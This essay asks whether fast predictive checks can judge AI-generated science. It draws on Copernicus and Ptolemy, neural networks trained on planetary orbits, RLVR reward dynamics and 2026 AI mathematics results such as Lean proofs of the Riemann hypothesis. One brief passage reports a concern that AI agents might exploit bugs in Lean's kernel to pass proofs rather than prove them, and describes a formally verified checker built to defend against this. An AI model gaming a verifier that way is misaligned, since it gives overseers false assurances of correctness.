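E(T) = (1/N) Σ (yⱼ − T(xⱼ))².

The judge keeps the theory with the lowest E.

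### A theory, a family and a programme

If all of a theory's numbers are fixed, the judge can calculate E at once, but measurement errors blur the comparison. Seen from the Sun, Ptolemy's and Copernicus's models of Mars typically differ by d = 1.5 arcminutes. If one of them is exactly right and observers typically err by σ, the judge needs about (4σ/d)² independent measurements to tell which one it is with reasonable confidence. If σ is 10 arcminutes, which is plausible for observations before Tycho, the judge needs more than 600. Measurements from the Earth at well-chosen moments would separate the models faster, because the models can then differ by about a quarter of a degree. Even so, Ptolemy and Copernicus each worked out the orbit of Mars from only a handful of observations.

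Most theories have adjustable numbers, so each is a family of possible versions. The judge fits each family to one set of data and calculates E on another, so extra adjustable numbers help only if they capture a pattern that recurs in the second set. (Akaike's formula serves the same purpose without a second set.) But the rule cannot distinguish two families that contain the same predictions. A deferent with an epicycle gives the same directions for Mars as two orbits round the Sun, so the best Earth-centred and Sun-centred versions will get the same score on any set of directions. The judge can use the scores to choose radii and periods, but not to decide whether the Earth or the Sun is at the centre.

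A research programme is harder to score, because its best theory may not exist yet. Let Pₜ be the set of theories that people have written within a programme by year t. The judge can calculate only the lowest E in that set. That number can fall as people add theories, but no measurement made in 1543 could have shown how far it would fall by 1609, when Kepler published the ellipse. For the direction of Mars from the Sun, the worst error of the Sun-centred programme fell from about 10 arcminutes to almost nothing.

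A low score therefore does the most damage when it stops people from writing further versions of a proposal. When sixteenth-century astronomers rejected *De revolutionibus*, copies survived, and Tycho and Kepler could still work from them. Training an AI model on such scores, by contrast, makes it less likely to produce anything resembling the proposals that scored badly.

### One round of training in 1543

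A developer could use RLVR to train a language model on the astronomy of 1543. The model would receive a table of old positions of Mars and make eight attempts at a program that computes the planet's longitude for any date. A checker would run each program on dates not in the table and give a reward of 1 if every answer fell within a set tolerance and 0 otherwise.

The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward. If two of the eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so those two score +0.75 and the other six score −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the text of the two successful programs slightly more probable and the text of the other six slightly less probable.

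Suppose four of the programs put the Earth at the centre, four put the Sun there, and all eight are about as accurate as the tables of the time. With a tolerance of 6 degrees they all pass, and with a tolerance of 1 arcminute they all fail. Either way, each program's result equals the average, so every score is 0 and training doesn't change the model. With a tolerance in between, some programs pass and others fail, mostly because of the periods and starting positions they use. Training then improves those numbers, while the share of Sun-centred programs drifts up or down by chance.

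A reward that is equal for both theories fails differently from one that favours the wrong theory. Nearly everything a model could have read in 1543 had the Earth at rest, so suppose only one proposal in a thousand is Sun-centred at the start. If Earth-centred programs score slightly higher, and each round cuts the odds of a Sun-centred proposal by 1 per cent, the odds fall to about one in 23 million after 1,000 rounds. If both kinds of program score the same, the odds stay near one in a thousand. The idea survives, but training doesn't make it more common, and a developer who looks only at the model's usual answers will probably never see it.

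Small differences in reward can also do more harm than their size suggests, because some widely used training algorithms divide each score by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose the reward depends on the size of the error, and every Earth-centred program is off by 9 arcminutes and every Sun-centred one by 10. After the division, the 1-arcminute difference counts as much as a 10-degree difference would. The fourth step can therefore hold even when the two theories are almost equally good, but this results from a detail of the algorithm that the developer could change.

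### Would gradient descent keep adding epicycles?

Patel raised a related worry in his interview with Nielsen, about neural networks trained directly on observations. Developers train nearly all such networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Patel imagined a world that had deep learning in 1500 but no modern astronomy. He thought a network trained on the planets' positions would just keep adding epicycles. To reach the Copernican system, it would have to swap the Earth and the Sun. He doubted that gradient descent alone would ever make that swap, because the swap would not make the predictions more accurate.

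Nielsen suggested that developers could push the model towards simplicity, for instance by repeatedly asking it for a shorter explanation that still explains most of what the previous one did. On this view, the complicated model is an early step towards a simpler theory.

The mathematics supports Patel about the epicycles. A planet that moves according to Kepler's laws follows exactly the same path as a point carried by an endless series of circles, each turning at a steady rate. For an orbit with a radius of about 1, the largest of them are these:

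| Part of the motion | Turns per orbit | Radius | Radius for Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset from the Sun | 0 | (3/2)e | 0.140 |
| Main circle | 1 | 1 − (1/2)e² | 0.996 |
| First epicycle | 2 | (1/2)e | 0.047 |
| Second epicycle | 3 | (3/8)e² | 0.0032 |
| Third epicycle | 1, backwards | (1/8)e² | 0.0011 |
| Fourth epicycle | 4 | (1/3)e³ | 0.0003 |

The first three rows are almost exactly Copernicus's model of Mars. Adding the next two circles would cut its worst error, as seen from the Sun, from about 10 arcminutes to about 2, and later circles would cut it further. Because these circles are part of the planet's real motion, the error on held-out data would fall too. A network rewarded only for accuracy would never have to abandon circles.

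Patel is less convincing about the swap. Exchanging the Earth and the Sun leaves every predicted direction the same, so the network doesn't have to pass through a period of higher error. The simplification can also happen in small steps. In the stripped-down version of Ptolemy's system, each planet has one circle whose period and starting position match the Sun's. Suppose training adds a small penalty for every separate number. Reusing the Sun's two numbers for Mars then lowers the penalty without changing the error, and the same is true for each of the other four planets. After these five steps, the model has 17 numbers instead of 27. The penalty would also favour an ellipse over a long list of circles, because the single number e fixes all the radii in the table.

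Nielsen's pressure towards simplicity could therefore produce most of what was right in the Copernican system. It would not produce a moving Earth, because Tycho's arrangement has the same 17 numbers. Developers would also have to supply the pressure and decide what counts as simple. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that research on AI in physics has mostly moved away from simplicity. Early programs extracted explicit equations from data, whereas many recent systems predict accurately without producing any equations.

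Nielsen's own example of a radical change, from Newton's gravity to Einstein's, depended on a conflict between two theories rather than on simplicity. Special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly, so Einstein knew that one of the two had to change. He found this conflict by comparing the theories, and could not have found it in a table of planetary positions.

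*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of how automated discovery systems decide what to accept, examines eight episodes in which particle physicists introduced a new concept. It finds that a method driven by measurements could account for only two. In four of the others, physicists introduced the concept to keep the theory consistent, and experimenters found the particles years or decades later. Physicists proposed the charm quark, for example, so that certain unwanted reactions would cancel out.

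### Going straight to Newton

A system with ample computing power might not need Copernicus. If it could propose Newton's law of gravity directly and calculate the resulting orbits, it would get Kepler's ellipses and immediately score well on a predictive check. It would then do no harm if the check did not favor Copernicus's theory, which mattered mainly as a step toward these later results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which compares tests of language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, similarly remarks that epicycles need not be harmful if there is enough computing power.

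Whether a system can skip the intermediate steps depends on where its search starts. Suppose it already assumes that the Sun attracts each planet with a force proportional to 1/rⁿ, and only has to find n. For a nearly circular orbit, the planet travels 360/√(3 − n) degrees between one perihelion and the next. With n = 2 this is exactly 360 degrees, but with n = 1.9 it is about 343, so the perihelion would slip back by about 17 degrees on every orbit. Astronomers would have noticed this error within a few years, and gradient descent could easily correct it.

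The hard part is arriving at the assumption. The system has to think of describing motion by acceleration and of treating the Sun as its cause, and neither idea predicts anything without the other. An exhaustive search over short formulas would eventually find the assumption, but the number of formulas grows exponentially with their length. Experiments on planetary motion show how much of the assumption the designers had to supply.

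### Networks that found the Sun-centred angles

The best-known experiment used SciNet, a neural network that Iten, Metger and colleagues built at ETH Zürich and described in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018). They simulated 3,665 weekly observations of the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, covering Copernicus's lifetime. One part of the network compressed each observation into two numbers. A second part updated these numbers for the next time step, and a third used the updated numbers to predict the next directions. After training, the two numbers were combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

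A commentary published by the American Physical Society concluded that SciNet had "switched from a geocentric to a heliocentric worldview" without being told to. Nautilus' *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (2019) was sceptical of such claims, which had led to the headline "Who needs Copernicus if you have machine learning?"

The geometry gives a good reason for scepticism. Ptolemy's deferent and epicycle for Mars correspond to the orbits of Mars and the Earth, so the two numbers inside SciNet fit Ptolemy's model as well as they fit Copernicus's. A network trained only on Mars and the Sun also could not have discovered that the same orbit of the Earth explains the motions of five planets.

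The angles came from the set-up as well as from prediction. Iten and colleagues simulated circular orbits at steady speeds and allowed the second part of the network only to add a constant to each number at every step. The network therefore had to find quantities that grow steadily, as the two angles do in their simulation. Steady growth of the angles is the old rule of uniform circular motion, which Kepler had to abandon. A later system, in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), used the same set-up and again found combinations of the two angles.

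*Exploring fundamental laws of classical mechanics via predicting the orbits of planets* (2021) trained another kind of network on Earth-centred positions. The network predicted new cases much better when the data included the Sun, which the paper takes as a hint that the solar system is Sun-centred. But Ptolemy also needed the Sun's position to place every planet, so this result fits his system just as well.

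In *Celestial Machine Learning*, Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues (2023) directly compared formulas centred on the Earth, the Sun and Mars. They used AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program that searches for short formulas that fit the data. They took the positions of Mars and the Sun as seen from the Earth in 1601 and 1602, converted them into a version for each centre, and pooled the formulas with the best trade-offs between accuracy and length. Seven of the nine best formulas were Sun-centred when the data were in x, y and z coordinates, but three of the four best were Earth-centred when the data were in angles and apparent sizes.

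Here the program did have a built-in preference for compactness, but the designers had supplied the Sun-centred coordinates. They had also asked for the distance between Mars and the Sun, which is much easier to calculate from the Sun. The shortest of the seven Sun-centred formulas is

r = √(x² + 1.178y²).

This is just Pythagoras's theorem for a point on a tilted plane. If the plane rises by z = 0.42y, then x² + y² + z² comes to x² + 1.178y². The program had found a real regularity, that Mars moves in a plane, but this formula would hold for an orbit of any shape in that plane.

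### Accurate orbits without a law of force

Vafa and his co-authors tested prediction on a much larger scale. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets moving round their suns in 10 million different solar systems. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens, the units of data that such a network reads. It predicted the planets' next positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

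To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, they trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. If it had already been using forces, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different nonsensical formulas, three of which did not include the distance between the planet and its sun. The same method gave Newton's law every time for a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

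Training on prediction alone had produced excellent predictions but no law of force. The comparison model got the right concept from its designers' choice of variables. However, little in the training data required the network to learn about forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' small pulls on one another, so Kepler's ellipses would have fitted the orbits as well as Newton's law did, and testing on more orbits of the same kind could not have distinguished the two.

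*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explained part of the failure and repaired it. Vafa's network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, with nothing to indicate which labels stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network was given.

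With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the result was reversed. The force came out at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. If a planet is at rᵢ now and was at rᵢ₋₁ one short time step Δt ago, its next position is approximately

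rᵢ₊₁ = 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − GM rᵢ Δt² / |rᵢ|³.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the Sun. A network given only two positions cannot trace an ellipse, so it has to calculate something like the last term.

The network that saw more past positions made the more accurate predictions. If each position has an error of σ, the straight-line part of the formula has an error of √5 σ, or about 2.2σ, whereas fitting a curve through 100 points averages out much of the error. A judge who kept the network with the lowest error would therefore have kept the one that fitted ellipses and discarded the one that had found the force. Of all these experiments, this comes closest to what the fourth step describes, although here the judge would have chosen Kepler's theory over Newton's.

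Prediction alone did not produce the force in this case either. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two, and they could find the force inside the network only because they knew what to look for. They also speculate, plausibly, that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data. If it does, a predictive check could favour it.

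### Systems that build their own concepts

Fang, Jian and colleagues at Peking University developed AI-Newton, a system that produces explicit laws (*AI-Newton*, 2025). The team ran it on noisy simulated data from 46 experiments with balls, springs, inclined planes and heavenly bodies. In up to 1,200 trials, it defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws on average, including Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

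AI-Newton works in small steps. For example, it defined a ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a spring, and later used mass in other laws. When a law that has held in several experiments fails in a new one, the system looks for a simple extra term that would make the law work again. The energy of motion stays constant when balls collide but not when a ball hangs from a spring, so the system added a term for the energy stored in the spring. An automatic system can in this way keep a promising law despite a failed prediction, much as Lakatos said scientists do with a research programme.

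Fang and colleagues gave AI-Newton a good deal of structure, although they describe it as having no prior physical knowledge. They specified which objects each experiment contained, supplied coordinates in space and time, and allowed only algebra and differentiation as operations. They also built in a step that reduces each set of laws to its simplest form. The concepts came from applying this preference for compactness to variables the designers had chosen.

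Favoring compactness can also discard valuable clues. AI-Newton can also define mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. This definition measures how strongly the ball resists a push, while the earlier one measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. The system finds that the two always agree and keeps only one, so the agreement between them is lost. Newton could not explain that agreement, and it later became one of Einstein's starting points for general relativity.

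Predictive checks can also fail when an AI system chooses its own variables. Scientists simplifying a complicated system often look for a few quantities whose future values can be predicted from their present ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applies this test to a deliberately empty description, which represents every state of the system as zero. Zero is always followed by zero, so the description predicts its own future perfectly. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem. A second test, for whether the description preserved quantities the experimenters had chosen beforehand, rejected it every time. A predictive check therefore works only if somebody other than the AI system decides what must be predicted.

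### Language models that already know the answer

A language model trained on texts about Copernicus, Kepler and Newton can give the right answer without discovering anything. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured how much this matters. A model with 20 billion parameters was given pairs of explanations from five episodes, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87 per cent of the time when the episodes had their usual names, but 48 per cent, about chance, when the names were disguised. It still identified relativity every time, apparently from the shape of the formula.

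In the blog post *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the researcher Panchekha describes trying to get round this by disguising the data. He simulated thirty years of observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet, as seen from an Earth-like planet. He gave about 15,000 of them to ChatGPT Pro without labels, and told it that they were measurements from a "nanocircuit" and that the underlying rule was simple and almost geometrical. The model soon tried circles and then added more and more frequencies, much as Patel had predicted for gradient descent. It also tried adding the points of two circles together, which Panchekha counts as a Sun-centred model, though the same sum describes a deferent and an epicycle equally well. After 67 minutes the model had not found the ellipses.

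This was a single run, and Panchekha admits that he may have made the task too hard by giving positions as angles on a sphere without mentioning the sphere. The post also predates the models of late 2026, so it is weak evidence of what they could do. Still, the model's instructions did not tell it to stop at circles, and when Panchekha later told it the answer, it agreed after another 41 minutes that the data supported that answer.

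Other researchers remove the knowledge instead of disguising the question. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a model with 110 million parameters on 2,851 general books, after filtering out passages about the Earth's motion, Copernicus and related subjects. He then trained a copy further on pre-Copernican astronomy, including the *Almagest*. Each version completed 1,680 sentences, such as one that opens with the observation that the planets sometimes seem to go backward. Another language model judged the completions.

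In 4.2 per cent of its answers, the general model clearly asserted that the Earth moves. The model with extra training in astronomy did so in 3.3 per cent. Neither developed the idea into a coherent account. De Bernardis suggests that the models recombined patterns from other texts, but there are simpler explanations. Some of the general books were fairly recent, so the filter may have missed traces of modern astronomy. Aristotle and Ptolemy also discuss a moving Earth in order to reject it. In any case, the models learned only to predict the next word, so the experiment does not test whether an astronomical check would favour either Ptolemy's system or Copernicus's.

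Larger models of this kind now exist. *Introducing talkie* presents one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Willison quotes its developers, who repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own. Talkie can't be used to test this, because Einstein completed the theory in 1915 and the books and journals in its training data discuss it. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), has an early enough cut-off.

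Talkie's developers tested it and similar models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, to see whether any of them contained information about events after their training text was supposed to end. Such tests are necessary because a modern editor's footnote, or even the software that turns scanned pages into text, can introduce later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that the developers avoided modern AI tools for converting the scans because these tools sometimes insert present-day facts. The paper also warns that telling a current model to forget everything after a certain date does not work reliably.

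If a model with a clean cut-off proposed general relativity, a predictive check on Mercury's orbit would be enough to pick the theory out from thousands of other proposals.

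## Where fast checks are enough

The conclusion that short-term predictive checks alone cannot judge AI-generated scientific ideas does not hold for every kind of result. Sometimes people only want to know whether a theorem follows from its axioms, where a storm will be on Friday, or what shape a protein has. They can check such an answer fairly soon, and a right answer will not score worse than a wrong one. AI has had its largest successes with results of this kind, above all in mathematics, where much has happened since Tao's interview.

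### Proofs

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician starts with two even numbers, 2m and 2n, and must supply a number whose double is their sum. Lean accepts a proof that supplies m + n, after confirming that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and rejects one that supplies mn. Longer proofs consist of many such steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them all.

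As long as the axioms are consistent, a false statement has no proof, so a checker that works properly never passes one. Checking examples is much less safe, even in mathematics. A good approximation to the number of primes below x is the integral

li(x) = ∫₀ˣ dt / ln t.

J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that li(x) is sometimes smaller than the number of primes up to x. The first such x is probably near 10³¹⁶, far beyond the range in which anyone has counted the primes. Li(x) is too large at every x from 2 upwards where anyone has compared it with the true count, so a judge who tested the rule "li(x) is always too large" on those data would find no exceptions.

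A proof checker gives no credit for partial progress. It withholds a certificate from an almost finished proof of a true theorem, just as it does from an attempt to prove a false one. Tao complained in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that AI tools either solved a problem or failed, and were very bad at identifying intermediate stages to work on first. This lack of credit for partial progress is the closest parallel in mathematics to what happened to Copernicus, but it is milder because a judge without a proof learns only that nobody has proved the theorem yet, and has no reason to prefer its negation. Mathematicians can also prove an intermediate stage as a theorem in its own right, as they did in work on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

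### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For s > 1 this is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that this real part is always exactly 1/2, which would mean that the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be.

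In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it did improve a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that obey the hypothesis. On 6 October, OpenAI published a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly the square root of x. For x = 10²⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, these limits are 10²¹ and 10¹².

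Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. He had made it with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers had accepted an exported copy of the proof. Two independent tools had also confirmed that the theorem it proves is word for word the one in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

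Using several checkers was a sensible precaution. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year. Some mathematicians worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's code.

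One part of the verification still required human judgement. Experts in Lean and number theory had to confirm that Mathlib's formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker would also certify a proof of a different statement. The formal statement is only a few lines long, and they had confirmed it long before.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft, so people could tell which of the two to rely on without waiting for the test of time.

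### Success rates since the interview

In March, Tao said that AI tools in systematic studies had a success rate of perhaps 1 or 2 per cent on any given open problem. AI tools had helped to solve about fifty of the more than 1,100 problems collected from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Hardly anyone had worked on nearly all of these fifty, and AI had stopped producing solutions on its own.

Several later figures also include the failures. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent, announced in May, that proposes proof strategies and checks each step in Lean. By August, according to a comment at Understanding AI, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, mostly less interesting ones. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported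 that OpenAI's October release, which included the quasi-Riemann proof, covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given its model. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved.

| Date | Problems attempted | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (Tao's estimate) | Any given open problem | – | 1–2% |
| May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| May 2026 | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | 44 | 9% |
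| August 2026 | 50 FrontierMath open problems | 3 | 6% |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | About 234 in full | 6% |

The lists differ too much in difficulty for the rates to show a clear trend, but Tao's figure was not far off for its time. He was more wrong about which problems would be solved. He expected a few prestigious ones to be solved by luck, through an approach everyone else had missed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous analyst djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

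The list of solved problems also includes VP ≠ VNP, for which Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November, both with Lean versions. The determinant of an n × n table of numbers is a sum of n! products, half of them with a minus sign. A computer can find it in about n³ steps because many of the products cancel. The permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. VP ≠ VNP implies that no sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. In a post titled *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called the result the most important of the year in computational complexity, at least for now.

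A low success rate matters little when checking is quick and reliable. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If failures cost as much as successes, and one attempt in seventeen gives a full solution, each full solution costs between $1,700 and $17,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts had instead produced a manuscript that a referee had to study for two weeks, refereeing them all would have taken about 150 years of work.

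OpenAI's release was only partly of this kind. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

### Hurricanes

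People deciding whether to evacuate a town want to know where the storm will go, so accuracy is the right measure of a forecast for this purpose. A five-day forecast can also be checked after five days. After the storm, meteorologists measure the distance between its predicted and actual positions, and average these errors over many forecasts.

By this measure, Google DeepMind's hurricane model is very good. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (Agence France-Presse, 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths more accurately, with errors up to 30 per cent smaller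 at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

Part of a season contains only a few storms, and errors in successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be in the same direction, as errors on successive nights were in Tycho's notebooks. The 30 per cent could therefore shrink with more data. But new data arrive every year, so forecasters can quickly correct a mistaken ranking.

An astrologer in 1600 who only wanted planetary positions could have chosen his tables by their accuracy, without deciding whether the Earth moves. The Copernican worry arises only when someone uses the accuracy of the forecasts to judge the ideas behind them.

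### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, and a long-running competition fairly tested those predictions. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have measured but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and the organisers compare them with the measurements. In 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about the width of an atom, roughly a third of the next best team's.

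Nielsen attributes most of AlphaFold's success to decades of experimental data. AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which crystallographers and other experimenters had been filling since 1971. Tao makes a similar point about Kepler when he says people should celebrate Tycho as well. Checking AlphaFold was fast because experimenters had already done the slow work of determining structures. In a field with no such archive, a developer would first have to obtain the measurements, for training as well as for testing.

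It is less clear whether AlphaFold explains how proteins fold. It may be a useful instrument that explains nothing, as Ptolemy's tables were for anyone who used them without believing in the epicycles. Or it may contain explanations that researchers might still extract by studying its internal workings. More radically, scientists could accept the trained network itself as a new kind of explanation, too large for a person to hold in mind but one they can still examine, compress and combine with others. The competition can't show which view is right, because the predicted shapes are the same in each case.

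The experiments on planetary orbits are a reason for caution about extracting explanations from neural networks. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly, yet they found no law of force in it. Liu and colleagues did find one, but they already knew what to look for.

### Answers and understanding

Mathematicians disagree about how much they gain from a correct answer they cannot follow. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the main value of a solution is the insight it gives, and that understanding cannot be separated from usefulness. People who don't understand a subject tend to ask the wrong question about it, so a correct answer may not be what they need. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's long papers on the abc conjecture. Even if they contain a valid proof, other mathematicians have not been able to absorb it, so it has had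 little effect.

Cohn grants that AI proofs may contain new and important ideas, but he complains that they are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation, and that working through one is unpleasant and brings little credit. He spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved, and he considers her solution a gain for himself because it opened up lines of research he could join.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further and deny that AI has really solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September, OpenAI had announced a proof that they can. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counted this as the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an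 intelligible one, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp and use elsewhere. Until recently, proofs were nearly always both, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without understanding why it worked. De Toffoli and Duede think a genuine solution must be both, and that OpenAI had so far supplied only an answer.

Whether to call such a proof a "solution" is mostly a question of wording, but the distinction is useful, and it also applies to insight without a complete proof. De Toffoli and Duede mention William Thurston's geometrization theorem, whose incomplete proofs carried a major insight but, according to two critics, left a roadblock for other mathematicians. A Lean proof would at least have shown them that the theorem was true.

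The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Alpöge's attempt at a written version passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that in a sense most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the October result. If he is right, then by November mathematicians already had much of what they could gain from knowing that the hypothesis is true, and most of what the full proof can add lies in its ideas, which nobody has yet extracted.

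Patel had asked Tao about almost exactly this situation. Suppose a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis contained a new construction as important as Descartes' coordinates, which let mathematicians treat geometry as algebra. In Lean it might look like an unremarkable function from numbers to numbers, so how would anyone notice it? A checker would not help, because a definition is neither true nor false, and Lean accepts any well-formed definition, whether fruitful or pointless. Similarly, a table of planetary longitudes could not distinguish Copernicus's model from Ptolemy's.

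Tao was less worried, because Lean separates each step so precisely that people can study it on its own. He expects some mathematicians to specialise in removing pieces from giant proofs to see which ones matter, while AI systems rewrite the rest more elegantly. People already do this for Erdős problems with proofs of about 3,000 lines, but Alpöge's proof is more than five thousand times as long.

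### Can solved problems produce new concepts?

There is a good case that Cohn's worry is temporary, because developers who reward only correct proofs will also get new ideas. Mathematicians have often found important concepts while trying to solve a particular problem. In the 1840s, Ernst Kummer was working on problems including Fermat's last theorem when he had to deal with number systems in which factorisation is not unique. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). He introduced "ideal numbers" to restore uniqueness, and they grew into one of the basic concepts of modern algebra. An AI system rewarded only for proofs might also have to invent concepts if a problem cannot be solved without them.

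The quasi-Riemann proof is the best evidence so far, because number theorists have analyzed it, beginning within two weeks. According to Quanta Magazine, it found hidden connections between old concepts and introduced no new ones, contrary to what mathematicians had long expected. Leech and colleagues describe a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) and a way of making two existing methods compatible. At least one follow-up paper has appeared, and four other papers in the same release cite the result. Tao said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and a connection was enough to prove the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

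Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised his own technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less related. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He called the solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) is sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions could do many new things with them. But he adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless people are happy to let AI apply the ideas as well.

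These examples count against any claim that quick checks produce only mechanical work. They do not yet include a new concept that other mathematicians have adopted, though two months is a short time to look for one. Tao also mentions the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved by having a computer check an enormous number of cases. No one has yet found a conceptual proof, and there may not be one. A reward based only on correctness would score the computer-checked proof as highly as a conceptual one.

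Outside mathematics, much valuable science relies on experiments that give results quickly. A microbiologist can find out overnight whether a compound stops a bacterium from growing. An AI system that proposed a thousand compounds could learn from the results within days, and the successful ones would be useful without anyone having to recognise a conceptual revolution. Finding out whether a compound cures patients takes longer than finding out whether it kills bacteria in a dish. Somebody also has to choose the experiment. Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that their intuition for setting up a new experiment feels like witchcraft to him.

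### Does the 2026 record refute Tao?

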